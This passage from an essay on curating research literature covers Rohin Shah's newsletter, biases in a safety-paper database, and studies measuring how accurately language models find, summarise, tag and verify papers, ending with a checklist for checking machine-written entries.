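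Readers also had to allow for Shah's policy of avoiding strong criticism. A mild opinion in the newsletter could mean either that he found a paper sound or that he was being polite. One commenter thought the policy suited a newsletter but said it also gave them less reason to write in with corrections. Shah advised anyone who wanted another view to start from a different person's annual literature review, choose the most interesting papers there, and look up his summaries of them.

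A formal rule for inclusion doesn't prevent uneven coverage. Riedel and Deibel found papers mainly by asking safety organisations for their publications, so they covered those organisations well and everyone else poorly. A researcher pointed out that they had listed one of Dan Hendrycks's first-author papers, which had co-authors at DeepMind, but left out another from the same year that had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-authors. The researcher worried that such omissions would hurt junior PhD students in particular, since the database was partly meant to help donors decide which organisations to fund.

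Riedel agreed that the coverage was unfair to unaffiliated researchers and added the missing papers, but he expected to drop them at the next review because their connection to transformative AI was too indirect. He said he would also drop many of the similar DeepMind papers. As a layman, he could not tell from an abstract which papers were important, and following citations took too long for the number of papers it turned up. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* acknowledges that "even a linkdump is plenty subjective".

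Shah also worried about information cascades, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and each new believer makes it look better supported. Nearly everyone in the field was reading his newsletter, so if he misjudged a paper, many researchers might accept his opinion and then take one another's agreement as confirmation.

A commenter thought the risk was very low because the newsletter clearly separated Shah's opinions from the papers' claims, and because people in AI safety were unusually alert to cascades. As a safeguard, the commenter suggested having two contributors publish different opinions of the same paper. Shah agreed about the alertness and called it his main reason for not being too worried. He did not accept the point about labelling, replying that newspaper readers also know they are reading a journalist, and many of them believe what they read anyway.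 He was mostly concerned about researchers judging work outside their own area, who have the most to gain from a summary.

Errors were harder to catch because people gave little feedback. Apart from one colleague, people commented on the content only about once every three or four weeks. One commenter suggested letting readers correct summaries before the email went out.

Shah also thought that an idea could spread this way only if he repeated it often. The clearest candidate was his opposition to the view of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that view was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. This is somewhat reassuring about large, familiar disputes, but less so about a minor paper that most subscribers knew only from Shah's summary, because few of them would have had a prior opinion to weigh against his.

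## What language models can take over and what still needs checking

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt every job a curator does. In recent tests, they copied text and numbers from papers almost without error, but they missed many older papers and often mistook a passing mention of a topic for a serious treatment of it.

### Finding papers

Researchers already use models to search the literature, often through "deep research" modes, in which a program runs many web searches and writes a report with citations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such searches miss. Schultz had led a review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe, so the team knew of 102 articles that use the phrase. In July and August 2026, they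 asked five tools to find those articles.

| Tool | Model | Articles found, of 102 | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |

Together the tools found 57 articles. Gemini named only 16 of the 35 articles it reported, so it may have found more than 16. Much of the shortfall was due to lack of access. The login opened subscription journals and let the tools into websites that had blocked them. One society's site had blocked automated requests from Claude Code, so Claude Code found none of the 11 articles there, even though they become free to read after a year.

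Paywalls matter less in machine learning, where most papers are on arXiv, but a paper's age may still matter. The five tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, so a curator should search separately for older works, such as the 1987 psychology paper on Gwern's scaling page.

Models also invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) covers models including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated, and only 31.8% had the correct title, identifier, journal, year and authors. In the Spanish plume searches, by contrast, every article the five tools named was real, though two of the reports gave some of them the wrong titles.

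Software can catch some of these errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten models and agents cited. Between 3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search) and 13% (Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode) didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. The researchers then let Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro call a short link-checking program while they answered, and the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1%. But a link checker would have missed the mistake in the 2025 shallow review of AI safety, which gave invented titles to correct links.

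### Summarising papers

Gwern's software copies abstracts instead of writing new summaries. His *Manual of Style* permits machine-written text only after "rigorous human polishing", and only if it is labeled with the model and the date.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. The ten models that wrote them are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2 and 3.3, Claude 2, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as too broad if it did any of the following when the original had not: state a result about particular people as if it held for a whole category, change a result from past to present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

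ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. For the medical articles, those odds were almost five times as high in machine summaries as in summaries by human experts.

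In one example, the original study found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the dose, the comparison and the duration. Less serious changes also counted, such as changing "did not result in" to "does not increase". Machine learning papers usually report results in the present tense anyway, so the percentages may not carry over to them, but missing conditions are a problem in any field.

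Newer models' summaries still lose to human ones in direct comparisons. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, without knowing which was which. They ranked the human summary higher in 66–90% of pairings, depending on the model and the collection of texts. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17–0.51 higher for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT and Claude scored 0.13–0.25 higher than humans for coherence, so a curator can't judge a machine summary by how well it reads.

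Accuracy also depends on the kind of detail being extracted. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) gave 18 papers on how strongly calcium binds to a heart protein to seven models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7. Each model read each paper five times. In a count by type of detail, the models gave the two binding measurements correctly in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but the form of the protein in only 80.7%. Averages by model for the measurements were lower, at 93–97%. About a fifth of all the details were right in some runs and wrong in others. Kimi scored 95.2% in one run and about 80% or less in the other four, so a single good run is weak evidence of reliability. The models' answers also revealed several errors in the reference data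 that experts had compiled by hand.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports no invented or distorted information from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro across 75 questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Answering a specific question may be easier than writing a summary because it doesn't require choosing which conditions to leave out.

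### Tagging, splitting and ordering

Gwern still tags papers by hand. In *Design Of This Website* he proposes training a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on the embeddings and tags of his existing annotations. Given a new paper's embedding, it would suggest the tags that similar papers already have. He thinks such a program could easily find the right tags for more than 90% of his annotations, but this is an untested estimate. Even if he is right, up to 2,000 of his 20,000 annotations would still need a person's attention.

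To fill a new tag, the curator would label a few examples and the program would rank every other entry by how likely it is to belong. The curator would then accept or reject the top entries, and the program would retrain on those decisions. But a missing tag can mean either that the tag doesn't apply or that nobody has considered it. Gwern suggests also recording "negative tags", so that the program stops proposing entries the curator has already rejected.

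Gwern proposes splitting an overgrown tag with k-means clustering, which sorts entries into a chosen number of groups with similar embeddings. The software would try between two and ten groups and show the most typical entries in each. A language model would suggest names for the groups, and the curator would pick the division that makes sense. Gwern expects this to cut several hours of work to about a minute, but he doesn't report testing it.

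Ordering by similarity is already in use on his site, under the name "Sort By Magic". The software starts with the newest annotation, moves to the entry with the most similar embedding, then to the nearest unused entry from there, and so on. Suppose that five papers lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, −1.2 and −2.2, and the list starts at 0. (Real embeddings have many more dimensions.)

| Method | Order | Distance between neighbours | Total |
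|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by distance from the start | 0, 1, −1.2, 2, −2.2 | 1 + 2.2 + 3.2 + 4.2 | 10.6 |
| Move to the nearest unused paper | 0, 1, 2, −1.2, −2.2 | 1 + 1 + 3.2 + 1 | 6.2 |

The first method jumps back and forth between the positive and negative papers. The second keeps each group together, with one large jump of 3.2 where the topic changes. The starting point also matters, since a list that began at −2.2 would total only 4.2.

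The method depends on what the embeddings capture. In the comments on Gwern's post *If you're not sure how to sort a list or grid*, a reader reports that it grouped his items by superficial features, such as starting with "what is". Gwern replied that his own annotations have a uniform format and extra information about links, which probably helps. His site also divides the sorted entries into clusters and labels them automatically. On the *‘newsletter/2024’ directory*, which contains only his news pages for one year, the labels "news-2024", "news-roundup" and "monthly-news" are almost completely uninformative.

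Mistakes in ordering do little harm, because every paper is still on the page. A wrong tag is worse, since a reader who looks only under the correct tag will miss the paper.

### Judging importance

Gwern's proposals all organise papers he has already chosen. Choosing papers is harder to automate. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 Spanish plume articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM and asked each tool to classify how the articles used the term. NotebookLM is a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, and it ran on Gemini 3.5. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discussed the term substantially. But of the 84 that only mentioned it in passing, Codex classed 79% as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%.

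The tools could still help with a first cut. Claude's shortlist would have had 52 articles instead of 102, without losing any of the important ones. A person would then have to remove 34 of the 52. The test also covered only whether an article discusses a topic, which is easier to judge than whether its results matter.

The tools also wrote overviews of the literature, which two experts scored without knowing which tool had written each one. Both found the overviews largely accurate but short on insight, perhaps partly because the prompt penalised unsupported statements and did not reward interpretation. One overview described the plume as a moist layer of air, an error that appears in several of the articles. Checking the overview against those articles would not have caught the error, so a curator also needs to know the field.

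### Checking an entry

A paper may not support the claim it's cited for, even if the link works. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the cited page supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. As the limit on searches and other tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

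These figures are rough, because a language model did the judging and counted uncertain cases as failures. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that the measured rate of unsupported citations depends on the checker, so rates from different studies aren't comparable. A curator also can't leave the checking to another model. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight models at deciding whether a source supports a claim. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 means accepting every supported claim and no others.

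A person can check a machine-written entry in these steps:

1. Open the link and compare the title, authors and year with the entry.
2. Find the passage behind the main claim. It helps to ask the model for an exact quotation, which a text search can locate. In the Spanish plume test, all of Codex's and Claude's quotations matched the articles word for word, but NotebookLM altered 7 of 101.
3. Compare every number, including its unit and what it is compared with.
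4. Compare the setting, such as the models, data and tasks in the experiment.
5. Look for limits that the summary has dropped. Gwern's comment on the Hex paper would fail at this step.
6. Label the entry, for example "Drafted by Claude Opus 5, August 2026; checked against the paper by J. Smith".

A curator with hundreds of entries may prefer to check a random sample, but a small sample without errors doesn't show that the whole list has few errors. If 10% of entries had errors, 30 random entries would all be correct about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Finding no errors in 30 entries therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the error rate, which would mean 50 faulty entries in a list of 500. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 entries without an error. By the same rule, the 75 faultless answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are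 compatible with an error rate of up to 4%.

### Summaries on demand or a kept list

Curators have less reason to store summaries if a model can summarise any paper in seconds. If a model finds a half-remembered result in five minutes and a list of 500 entries takes one, the list saves four minutes per use instead of 14. It must then be used 1,250 times, rather than 357, to recover the time spent writing it. Models can also speed up the writing. If drafting and checking an entry takes four minutes instead of ten, the number of uses needed falls to 500, which is still more than 357.

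An answer generated on demand can also be more current than a bibliography. If a model has access to later papers, its answer would probably include the warning about the 2020 scaling laws that Gwern's scaling page lacks.

But a list also records what one person chose and what they thought at the time. Shah looked up papers in his spreadsheet partly to recall his own opinions of them, which no model could have reconstructed from the papers. Dated judgements also let readers see whether the curator wrote them before or after a correction appeared. In the Spanish plume test, the models did worst at selection, so a reader who asks a model for the important papers on a topic may get a long list of marginal ones. Readers can combine the two by giving a model a curated list and asking it to search there first.

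The objection therefore applies to entries that contain only an abstract or a neutral summary, including many of the automatic annotations on Gwern's site, but not to a comment like "wrong, but why?". He wrote that comment in a few seconds, and a reader could not get it from the paper's abstract.
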